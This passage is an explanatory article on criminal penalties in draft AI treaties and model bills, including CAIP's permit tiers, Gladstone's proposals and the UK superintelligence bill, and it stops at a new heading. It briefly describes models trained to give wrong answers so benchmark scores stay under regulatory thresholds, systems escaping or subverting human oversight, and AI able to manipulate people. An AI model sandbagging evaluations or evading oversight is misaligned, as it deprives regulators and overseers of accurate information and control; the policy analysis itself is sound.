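# Criminal penalty provisions in draft AI treaties and model frontier AI bills

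## The drafts, their authors and the legal terms needed to read them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, advocacy groups, research institutes and a few legislators have drafted treaties and bills that would ban training such models beyond a certain point, or allow it only under licence. Some of these drafts include criminal penalties, so an engineer or executive who broke the rules could go to prison. Their drafters worry that a company will build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, and lose control of it. At the start of December 2026, none of the criminal provisions was law.

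### The documents in date order

The earliest texts are draft treaties, which are proposed agreements between states. Private groups wrote them, and no government has negotiated them. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision is a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. Another draft, the *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, dates from the same year.

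The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, then wrote two model bills, neither of which is law. Model bills are complete draft statutes for legislators to introduce or borrow from. CAIP posted the first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (CAIP, *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024), on 11 March 2024 and formally launched it on 9 April. The launch announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (CAIP, 2024), lists civil and criminal liability among the key provisions. CAIP published the second, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. According to CAIP (2025), it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

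Two versions of another draft treaty come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. The first, with annotations, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's governance team published a revised text in a November 2025 report. The announcement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the revised text as an example of what a coalition led by the United States and China might sign. Neither version has any official standing. Below, "the MIRI treaty" refers to the first version and "the MIRI agreement" to the second.

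In September 2026 the subject reached two legislatures. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it in the House of Commons on 8 September as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK Security Bill). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government did not support the bill and that its second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November. ControlAI released its full draft before Sobel presented the bill, so some of the wording may have changed.

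The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the US Ban Act), sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it as "forthcoming" on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it had no bill number that day.

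### How a private draft becomes law, or fails to

Only a member of the legislature can introduce a bill, though anyone can write one. The Center for AI Policy therefore offered its 2024 text to congressional offices, hoping they would use "part or all" of it, and its staff were willing to adapt portions on request. A model bill can have influence without passing as a whole, because another statute may include one of its definitions or penalty clauses.

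In the US Congress, a new bill receives a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stop. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders proposal, is numbered S. 4214 and listed as introduced in the Senate in its official copy, dated 25 March. A bill that gets out of committee must pass the House and the Senate in identical words, and ending debate in the Senate to force a vote usually takes 60 of the 100 members. The President then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber.

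A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. One proposal for an AI safety review office was dated 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the last Congress ended. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, now marks it as defunct. Unless both chambers pass the US Ban Act before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for closer oversight of the industry.

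The UK Security Bill is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member who is not a minister. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The page for another private member's bill of the same session, UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), shows the usual next stages: a second reading, a committee stage for line-by-line scrutiny, a report stage and a third reading. The House of Lords then repeats the whole sequence. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns the bill into an Act.

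Most private members' bills run out of time. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for them and gives priority to bills whose sponsors won places in a ballot. When debate closes on a Friday afternoon, the clerk reads out the titles of the bills still waiting, and a single member can stop a bill from advancing by calling "Object". An extract from Hansard, the official record of debates, on the monitoring site Westminster Brief shows this happening to four bills in a row, on subjects from pet microchips to the British Indian Ocean Territory, with each moved to a later Friday. A private member's bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only one stage for an earlier attempt to regulate AI by this route, a first reading in the Lords on 4 March 2025, in a session that has since closed.

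A private member's bill has a better chance of passing with government support because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. The Abortion Act 1967 began as a private member's bill and passed after the government gave it extra time. Sobel's bill does not have government support, although more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service Out-Law, says private members' bills very rarely become law. Sponsors often also use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes.

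### Why a treaty does not by itself send anyone to prison

A treaty normally binds the states that join it, not the people who live in them. Suppose Britain joined an agreement that capped the size of AI training runs, and a company in London exceeded the cap. Britain might be responsible to the other parties for failing to prevent it. The company's engineers would have committed no crime unless a British statute made the training run an offence, because in British law a treaty changes nobody's rights or duties until Parliament legislates. American courts can apply some treaties directly, but only an Act of Congress can create a federal crime.

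Treaty-makers can close this gap with a duty to penalise, a clause that requires each state to punish persons under its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains one, and Britain fulfilled it with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. British prosecutors bring chemical weapons cases under that Act in ordinary British courts.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague can also try individuals, but only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. To try AI developers in an international court for an unlawful training run, states would have to amend the ICC's founding statute or set up a new tribunal.

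### Terms of criminal law

Every offence forbids some act or omission, called the prohibited conduct. Most also have a fault element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it an offence to intentionally deploy an ASI system. Deployment is the prohibited conduct and intention is the fault element, so a technician who released such a system by accident would not commit that offence.

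The choice of fault element can decide a case. Intention is hard to prove against a developer who claims to have been building a better coding assistant, not superintelligence. Recklessness applies more broadly because it covers people who take an unjustified risk without wanting the result. Statutes differ on whether the accused must have been aware of the risk or it is enough that a reasonable person would have stopped.

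US federal law classes a crime as a felony if the maximum sentence is more than one year in prison, and as a misdemeanour if the maximum is one year or less. A first offence of simple drug possession, for example, is a misdemeanour. The US Ban Act proposes prison terms of up to 20 years, which would make its offence a felony.

England and Wales abolished the distinction between felony and misdemeanour in 1967, and offences are now classified largely by the type of court that tries them. Conviction on indictment means conviction in the Crown Court, normally by a jury, where the heaviest sentences are available. Magistrates deal with lesser offences through a quicker procedure, called summary trial, and have limited sentencing powers. ControlAI's draft makes its main ASI offences punishable "on conviction on indictment", which marks them as serious crimes.

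A civil penalty is a sum owed for breaking a rule, without any criminal conviction. The authority imposing it usually has to show only that the breach more likely than not occurred, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under the same draft, suppliers of computing power would owe a civil penalty if they failed, without reasonable excuse, to keep a register of their customers.

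### Terms of computing

Several of the drafts define what they forbid by the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many that drafters write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

A common rule of thumb gives the total for a language model. Multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on), and multiply the result by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text comes to

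6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

A training threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In the MIRI agreement, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP and the strict upper limit is 10^24. According to Stan, the pause in the US Ban Act covers systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, which is ten times MIRI's upper limit. The 2025 CAIP bill bases its exemption on training costs instead, with a floor of $1 billion.

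Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. MIRI suggests that facilities with the equivalent of no more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could go unmonitored. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, but only 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring is meant to begin. A regime that relied on the chip limit alone would therefore miss some runs that the rule on training computation is supposed to catch.

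Drafters of criminal law like compute thresholds because a court can count operations more easily than it can measure intelligence. But the count is only a proxy. As training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP, so a threshold that once marked the frontier may come to include ordinary products or miss dangerous ones. Drafters must also specify whether post-training, the further training that follows a model's first large run, counts towards the total.

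### A ban is not always a crime

A legal text can ban an activity without making it a crime. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, and a company that breaks the prohibition faces an administrative fine, a kind of civil penalty. Nobody gets a criminal record under the Act itself. British drafters who want to create a crime generally write that a person "commits an offence", while an American federal statute typically provides that whoever does the act shall be fined or imprisoned on conviction. A reader cannot tell whether a breach is a crime from the word "prohibited" or from the presence of a fine. In ControlAI's draft, a developer who failed without reasonable excuse to take the required safety precautions would commit an offence, although the only punishment is a fine. A computing supplier fined for not having a customer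 register might pay a comparable sum without having committed a crime.

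## Crimes of training or using AI without a permit

A licensing law allows an activity for people who have a permit and punishes those who do it without one. Many countries already control explosives and nuclear reactors this way. The 2024 CAIP bill would do the same for AI by creating a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), and requiring developers of the most capable systems to get its permission at several stages. Section 15 sets out the crimes.

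The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*, soon after its launch. He quotes several definitions in full but paraphrases the offences, although a court would go by the statute's exact words. He also does not report a fault element for every offence.

### When a system needs a permit

The bill sorts AI systems into tiers by level of concern. A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and its developer has no obligations to the agency. Initially, any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP would fall into this tier.

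The medium-concern tier begins at 10^24 FLOP, about the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example above. It covers systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability, such as substantially speeding up the development of bioweapons or cyberattacks. Developers need no permit, but they must register a training plan in advance that states who is responsible, the maximum computation, the system's purpose and where it will be trained. They must then test the system every month. If it scores 80 per cent on any of the benchmarks (standard tests of ability) named in the bill, they must report the result and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

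High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. This is the lowest tier that requires a permit, so not having one can be a crime. A system can enter the tier partway through training. Suppose a company registers a medium-concern system in January, and the system scores 81 per cent on its April test and becomes high-concern. The company could lawfully train it without a permit in March but would need one to continue in May.

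The bill also provides for a higher, "extremely high-concern" tier, which FAISA would have 12 months to define and 30 months to set deployment requirements for. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz thought that no system dangerous enough for this tier could at present meet such tests, so the tier would in practice be a ban.

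The compute count covers only the "final training run". A developer might argue that a long round of post-training was a separate run and did not count, although the monthly tests would still detect any jump in ability. The bill requires the agency's head to review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that are inadequate. A revised threshold would change who needs a permit, and therefore who commits a crime, without a new vote in Congress. Mowshowitz objected that the review should also remove thresholds that had become unnecessary. A grandfather clause would exempt systems that already existed when the bill passed.

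### The four permits

A company that trains and sells a high-concern system would need four separate permits.

| Permit | What it covers | When the holder must apply again | What the agency considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of computing equipment | On substantially changing or adding to the equipment | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
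| Training | One AI system | On adding features that the original permit did not include | Predicted capabilities, a compute budget, plans to halt if results differ from predictions, safeguards against the system escaping |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | For any other set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, the danger of the weights themselves |
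| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | On substantially changing the model or its users | Evidence of alignment, the ability to trace use and shut the system down, the risk of catastrophic misuse |

Panels of three randomly chosen officials, called AI Judges, would decide applications within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. An applicant could appeal to a board inside the agency and then to the courts. The panels would score each application against published criteria, including the applicant's resources and reputation, so a company could meet every technical requirement and still be refused. Mowshowitz worried that officials might use this discretion to favour established firms or punish people they disliked. The discretion also affects criminal liability, because a refusal is one of the facts that can make training a felony.

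The bill treats narrow AI systems more leniently. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), CAIP's executive director, wrote that the bill explicitly exempts harmless systems such as weather forecasting models, rejecting a critic's claim that it would regulate them. Mowshowitz instead describes a fast-track form of less than two pages, for which weather forecasters, self-driving cars and fraud detectors would qualify. If a forecaster has to file the form, one who forgets might be operating without a permit, a risk that a full exemption would remove.

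### The felonies

Section 15 has five felonies, with prison terms that Mowshowitz gives as 10 to 25 years.

A person commits the offence of defying an emergency order by ignoring the order and failing to take the steps within their power to comply. An engineer who cannot shut the system down is therefore not liable for failing to do so. Mowshowitz reports no separate fault element, but a person can hardly ignore an order without knowing about it. For comparison, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would criminalise only wilful violations of its emergency orders, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

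The reach of this felony depends on what the government may order. Under the CAIP bill, an emergency order could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work. It could also require any other step that the agency's head thought necessary to address an imminent major risk, provided the step was consistent with the bill. Mowshowitz reads the bill as letting the President declare an emergency for up to a year before needing Congress. Green-Lowe says the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

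One offense is training an AI system after applying for a permit and being refused. The fault element is knowledge, or close to it. If the prosecution proves that the defendant received the refusal and then started the training run, the defendant can dispute little about their state of mind.

Knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit is a felony. The agency can attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computation or attempts by hired specialists to break into the system. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant knew of the breach. If a permit caps a run at a certain number of FLOP and a faulty counter lets the run go over, an engineer who trusted the counter has not committed this felony, but a manager who saw the correct figure and let the run continue has committed it.

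The CAIP bill would make it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a permit application. An honest mistake about a model's abilities would not be an offence. Federal law already makes it a felony to lie knowingly and wilfully to a government agency about something material, but the bill would add a heavier penalty for lies about AI.

An applicant commits the crime of *fraudulently promising precautions* by lying about its own plans. For example, a company might promise round-the-clock monitoring that it does not intend to pay for. The prosecution would have to show that the company did not intend to keep the promise when it made it, perhaps using internal messages or a budget with no money for the work. A company that meant to keep its promise but cut the monitoring a year later has not committed this fraud, though it may have knowingly broken a condition of its permit if the permit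 required monitoring.

Mowshowitz thought these offences reasonable because people would go to prison only for knowingly breaking the rules or openly defying them. He accepted that ten years might be too harsh for an engineer who disregarded the conditions of an approval, and hoped prosecutors would pursue more senior people instead.

### The misdemeanours

The four lesser offences carry six months to a year, plus fines.

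Mowshowitz gives no fault element for the offence of using or improving a frontier model without a permit. If the statute has none either, American courts would usually presume that Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge. The presumption is weaker for regulatory offences with light penalties, so the outcome would be uncertain. Fault matters a great deal here because the offence includes mere use, and a person who downloads a powerful model from the internet may not know that it needs a permit.

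Reckless breach of a requirement occurs when a person's recklessness leads to a failure to meet the requirement. For example, a security chief who ignored repeated warnings about an unlocked server room would commit this offense if the company fell below the standard as a result.

*Submitting an application known to be incomplete or misleading.* The applicant must know about the defect, as in the felony of making false statements, but a misleading application may contain only true statements. For example, a developer could report nine reassuring safety tests and omit a tenth that went badly. Mowshowitz was unsure where a court should draw the line between the two offences. A dishonest applicant would likely argue that they had only left something out.

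The crime of deliberately lowering a benchmark score has the most demanding fault element in section 15, since the developer must sabotage the score on purpose and do so to reduce scrutiny by regulators. The tier system creates the motive, because a medium-concern developer can carry on training with a score of 79 per cent but must stop and apply for a permit at 80. A developer could hide a model's real ability by training it to give wrong answers on the test.

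Mowshowitz argued that this last offence should be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application and may be worse. His argument is the stronger one. The agency relies on benchmark scores to identify dangerous systems, and a false score can keep a system out of the permit process. It is also odd to make a false statement in an application a felony but not a rigged test that deceives the same officials about the same thing. Prosecutors could sometimes get around this by charging the developer under the existing law on false statements, which also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme.

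### The developer who never applies

Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that the penalties give developers an incentive not to apply for a permit. A developer who applies, is refused and builds the system anyway commits a felony, while one who builds the same system without ever applying commits only the misdemeanour of using or improving a frontier model without a permit.

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Take a developer who is determined to train the system whatever the agency decides, and call the chance of a refusal *p*. Suppose the chance of being caught and convicted is the same whether or not the developer applies, and call it *q*. Use the shortest felony sentence, 10 years, and the longest misdemeanour sentence, 1 year. Then

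expected sentence after applying = *q* × *p* × 10 years

expected sentence without applying = *q* × 1 year.

Applying is the worse choice whenever *p* is more than 10 per cent. The real threshold is probably lower, since the agency would watch a company it had just refused more closely than one it had never heard of. Developers with the weakest safety plans would have the most reason not to apply, because they are the most likely to be refused.

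The calculation does not apply to a company that would obey a refusal. Such a company risks only time and fees by applying, and may get permission to train. Most large AI developers would obey, because they need investors and customers and could not easily hide a large computing cluster.

A drafter could defend the difference on the ground that a developer who goes ahead after a refusal knowingly defies officials who have examined the plan and judged it unacceptable. A developer who never applied may not have realised that the system had become high-concern. British road traffic law makes a similar distinction. Driving without a licence normally brings a fine, but driving after being disqualified by a court can bring a prison sentence.

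This defence works for a developer who made a mistake about the tier, but not for one who knew the system needed a permit and kept quiet to avoid a refusal. That person has also defied the law and denied the agency any chance to review the plan.

Other parts of the bill may narrow the gap, but they do not close it. FAISA would track high-performance AI hardware, so it might notice an unlicensed run. The government could order the developer to stop, but only in an emergency and only if FAISA had found the run. Continuing after such an order would be a felony. Section 14 also makes developers strictly liable for damage, meaning that victims need not prove carelessness, and allows punitive damages. But damages come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is the loss of control that CAIP fears.

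The simplest fix would be to make it a felony to train a high-concern system without a permit while knowing that one is required, whether or not the developer has applied. The felony could also cover people who deliberately avoid finding out whether they need a permit, for example by skipping the monthly tests. The misdemeanour would still apply to careless developers and to people who only use an unlicensed model. Mowshowitz similarly writes that someone who knowingly improves a frontier model without a permit should not "get off light".

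The new offence should also explicitly include training. He paraphrases the misdemeanour as using or improving a frontier model, so a defence lawyer could argue that a company training its first model from scratch has not improved one.

### What changed in the 2025 bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) kept the basic plan in its 2025 bill. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would still issue deployment permits. The bill also includes hardware security rules, new rules on liability for damage, and emergency powers. CAIP said the emergency provisions would include compensation for innocent parties.

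The bills differ mainly in who checks the systems. Under the 2024 bill, the agency's own panels would judge applications with help from private evaluators, and outside audits would be one possible condition of a permit. Under the 2025 bill, independent private auditors would have to confirm that a developer's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate before it could receive a deployment permit. The new office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards.

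Private audits complicate any offence of lying to the regulator. A developer might lie to an auditor, who then repeats the lie to the government in good faith. The auditor has not knowingly made a false statement, and the developer may not have made one to the government. A drafter can address this by making it an offence to deceive an auditor, or by requiring the developer to sign the audit file before it goes to the agency. A corrupt or careless auditor is another risk, since a favourable report would help the developer get a permit.

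CAIP's 2025 bill also starts at a much higher threshold than its 2024 bill. The 29-day run on a thousand H100s described earlier would reach the 2024 bill's medium-concern tier and cost about $1.4 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The 2025 bill's floor is $1 billion. The two figures correspond to different duties, because the 2024 tier required only registration and testing, but many companies in the 2024 bill's lower tiers would have had no duties under the 2025 bill.

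The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) highlighted criminal liability when it launched its first bill. Its announcement of the second bill does not mention crimes, and describes liability reform as a standard of care and clear rules on damages. This suggests that CAIP was putting less weight on prosecution, or at least saw less advantage in advertising it. The announcement only lists highlights, so it does not show whether the bill itself contains offences.

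Despite the change of tone, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not think the danger had shrunk. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the second bill ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival. A legislator who borrowed only the permit system would have to make sure it carried some penalty.

### Gladstone AI's recommendations

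Several ideas in the 2024 bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also appear in a plan that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. The plan carries a notice that it does not represent the government's views. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which summarises the plan, calls for a licensing agency named the Frontier AI Systems Administration, almost the same name as that of the agency in CAIP's bill. It also proposes a "criminal and civil liability regime" that could determine how far people at every level of the AI supply chain are to blame for accidents and for the use of AI as a weapon. CAIP said its bill corresponded to this part of the plan, though it did not agree with every suggestion.

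Gladstone's plan was stricter than CAIP's on training. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that under the plan, Congress would make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of smaller frontier models would need permission to train and deploy them. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous.

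Gladstone bases its limits on the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. Its example sets limits so that training an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, describes the resulting tiers, which begin at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, with development forbidden in the highest. An outside estimate put the training compute of GPT-4, which was already on sale, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the legal limit. Mowshowitz thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic level for a complete ban. A reply from the report's side said that the numbers only illustrated the method and that regulators should set their own.

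The plan argues that the stakes justify criminal penalties for sufficiently brazen or damaging violations. Mowshowitz agreed that ignoring a direct order to stop should be a felony. He thought that punishing any breach of a licence's "conditions" was too vague, and wanted drafters to define the offences more narrowly. The CAIP bill partly addresses this by imposing the penalty only for knowing breaches.

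Gladstone's most contentious proposal concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to TIME, the plan urges the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible punishment. Edouard Harris, one of its authors, said that his team had spent a long time looking for a way to avoid recommending this. They were persuaded by how cheaply users can remove a model's safety features once they have its weights. Developers also cannot recall published copies if they later discover a danger.

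The CAIP bill contains no such ban. It requires officials to weigh both the benefits and the risks of open development, and forbids them to reject a model automatically because it is open. Mowshowitz thought that this made little difference in practice. A developer who has published the weights cannot trace the users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent changes to it or shut it down, and users can train away its alignment. By his count, an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for a deployment permit, so an honest panel would have to refuse the permit.

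Under Gladstone's proposal, publishing the weights of a sufficiently powerful model could itself be a crime, whereas under the CAIP bill the developer's guilt would depend on the permit. Mowshowitz describes the bill's felony as training a system after being refused a permit. If the clause is that narrow, a company could train a system lawfully, fail to get a deployment permit, publish the weights anyway and face only a misdemeanour charge. A drafter worried about irreversible releases would need to extend the felony to deployment.

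Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that he sympathised with the concern about open models but asked whether a US ban would simply send their developers to Europe, a problem that better drafting cannot solve.

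## The British bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime

The UK Security Bill would ban artificial superintelligence and some of the research that might lead to it. A person who broke the main ban could go to prison for life. The bill has no permits, whereas under the 2024 CAIP bill a developer could lawfully train a dangerous system after getting one. The fullest version of the UK bill is a 42-section draft that ControlAI wrote in May 2026.

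### Defining superintelligence by the power to defeat the state

Section 3 defines an ASI system as an AI system able to do serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition of "AI system" is broad enough to include many spam filters, because it covers any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.

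The definition does not mention intelligence. A system that beat every human at mathematics would qualify only if it could also threaten the state, while a much narrower system that specialised in disabling military networks might qualify.

Sobel argued in PoliticsHome in July 2026 that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", rather than a weapon for a country to use. The draft's definition is broader because it does not require a system to act by itself, so it could cover a cyberweapon that used AI but stayed under its operators' control. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another proposal that Sobel supported, defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" would probably exclude such a cyberweapon.

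Lawyers could also argue about how many of the authorities a system must be able to defeat. The draft joins the four with "and", so the defence might say a system must be able to defeat them all. A prosecutor might answer that evading the police is enough if the damage to national security is serious. Either way, nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so a jury would have to rely on experts' predictions.

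### Precursor skills

The bill reduces this difficulty by also covering steps towards superintelligence. A precursor skill is an AI capability whose growth suggests that a system is getting close to ASI. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them in regulations, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act:

- cyberattack, the ability to break into computer systems and networks without permission;
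- human manipulation, the ability to persuade or deceive people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public;
- financial resource acquisition, the ability to obtain or control enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services, staff or other resources;
- high-risk technology development, the ability to design, make, modify or buy dangerous technologies, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

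A system must have the skill "independently", meaning that people give no meaningful direction to the important steps. The skill still counts as independent if a person only supplies money or passwords, or carries out the system's instructions. For the manipulation skill, the draft excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as expression, so a chatbot would not have the skill merely because it changed people's political opinions.

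Some of these definitions cover much more than rogue AI. A hedge fund's trading program may adapt to the market, trade without a person approving each decision, and earn money that could pay for services. Under a literal reading, this program has the financial skill. High-risk technologies include vehicles and unmanned systems that can cause physical harm, so a program that designs delivery drones might have the technology skill. An engineer who improved either program might violate section 7, which makes it a crime to work on improving such skills. The engineer could argue that progress in a precursor skill must also be a reasonable sign of approaching ASI, and that better trading isn't one. That reading is sensible, but an engineer who relied on it would risk a life sentence.

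### Automated AI research

A precursor accelerant is a technical goal that, if achieved, would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names one, "automated AI research and development", which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The research might involve choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, generating training data, changing the feedback a model learns from, running a whole engineering project or designing AI chips.

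A system has material autonomy if it determines or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A programming assistant that writes training code to an engineer's specification would not have material autonomy. An agent that runs overnight, choosing experiments, carrying them out and planning more from the results, probably would, unless someone approved each round.

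A laboratory could therefore avoid the accelerant rules by having a person sign off before every stage. The draft does not specify how closely that person must review the work. A manager who approved fifty AI-written research plans an hour might keep the laboratory within the law. ControlAI prevented this for precursor skills by excluding "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but left those words out of the accelerant definition. Adding them would be an easy improvement.

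The skills and the accelerant would have no legal effect until the Home Secretary made the regulations. The Home Secretary "must" make them, but the bill sets no deadline, although it allows only six months for the rules on self-reporting and whistle-blowing. A reluctant government could therefore delay them. The basic ban on developing ASI would apply once the Act came into force, three months after Royal Assent, but until the regulations were made, prosecutors would have to prove a connection with ASI in each case without relying on the definitions of precursors.

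### The offences and their fault elements

The draft sets out its offences in several places.

| Section | Prohibited conduct | Fault element |
|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop an ASI system or facilitate its development | Intention |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk developing an ASI system or facilitating its development | Recklessness, as defined in section 8 |
| 9 | Deploying or operating an ASI system | Intention |
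| 13(9) | Failing to take the precautions set by regulations | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence |
| 14 | Pursuing a precursor accelerant | Intention |
| 19 | Giving false or misleading information, or destroying, altering or hiding required information | Intention to conceal |
| 25(8) and 30 | Obstructing an inspector | Intention, without reasonable excuse |
| 25(8), 29(7) and 30 | Disobeying an inspector's requirement, a notice or an emergency direction, or refusing to assist | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence |

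Section 9 does not specify whether a person must know that a system is an ASI to be guilty of deploying it. English courts normally presume that a serious offence requires guilty knowledge, so a hospital that installed a diagnostic program without realising what it could do would probably not be guilty.

The bill has no offence of reckless deployment. Suppose a British company bought a powerful foreign model and put it into service without checking its abilities. The company would not be guilty under section 9 if the model turned out to be an ASI system. A prosecutor could argue under section 7 that the company had recklessly facilitated ASI development, but this would be difficult unless the company had also trained the model further. The omission is surprising, since careless deployment could be as dangerous as careless training.

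### How improving a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence

Few companies would admit that they intended to build something able to defeat the British state. Even a company that advertised its work on superintelligence could say that it meant an AI something like a brilliant scientist, with no power over the army or the police.

Section 7(2) removes most of this difficulty for the prosecution. A prosecutor could prove intentional facilitation in four steps:

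1. Regulations list the skill in question, such as cyberattack, as a precursor skill.
2. The defendant carried out the activities intentionally.
3. The activities were designed to produce a material improvement in that skill.
4. Under section 7(2)(a), such activities count as designed to facilitate the development of an ASI system, which section 7(1)(a) forbids.

The prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant wanted ASI or thought it was possible. The model's skill does not have to improve either, because the offence depends on the aim of the activities. A team that tried and failed to make a model better at breaking into networks could be guilty.

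Section 7(2)(b) treats work on a precursor accelerant the same way. A laboratory that built an autonomous AI researcher would be facilitating ASI under section 7 and pursuing an accelerant under section 14, with the same maximum penalties. The separate offence is slightly easier to prosecute because section 14 does not mention ASI systems, so the jury would not have to consider them.

### The excuses that the bill rules out

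Section 7(3) rules out three defences to a charge of intentional development. Defendants cannot rely on having meant to produce benefits "of any kind", so intending to cure cancer would not be a defence. They also cannot rely on having followed voluntary safety measures, such as industry codes or a company's own safety policy, or on having done the forbidden work as an adjunct to research for another purpose.

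The exclusion of voluntary measures applies only to arrangements that the law does not require. A developer could still tell the court that it took every precaution in the Home Secretary's regulations, but the draft does not make this a defence to intentional development.

Ruling out good motives makes sense for someone trying to build ASI, because an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous if a cancer charity built it. The rule is harder to justify for someone who has only improved a precursor skill. Security companies need to know how to attack networks to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the draft has no exception for them.

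### Recklessness and the presumption of risk

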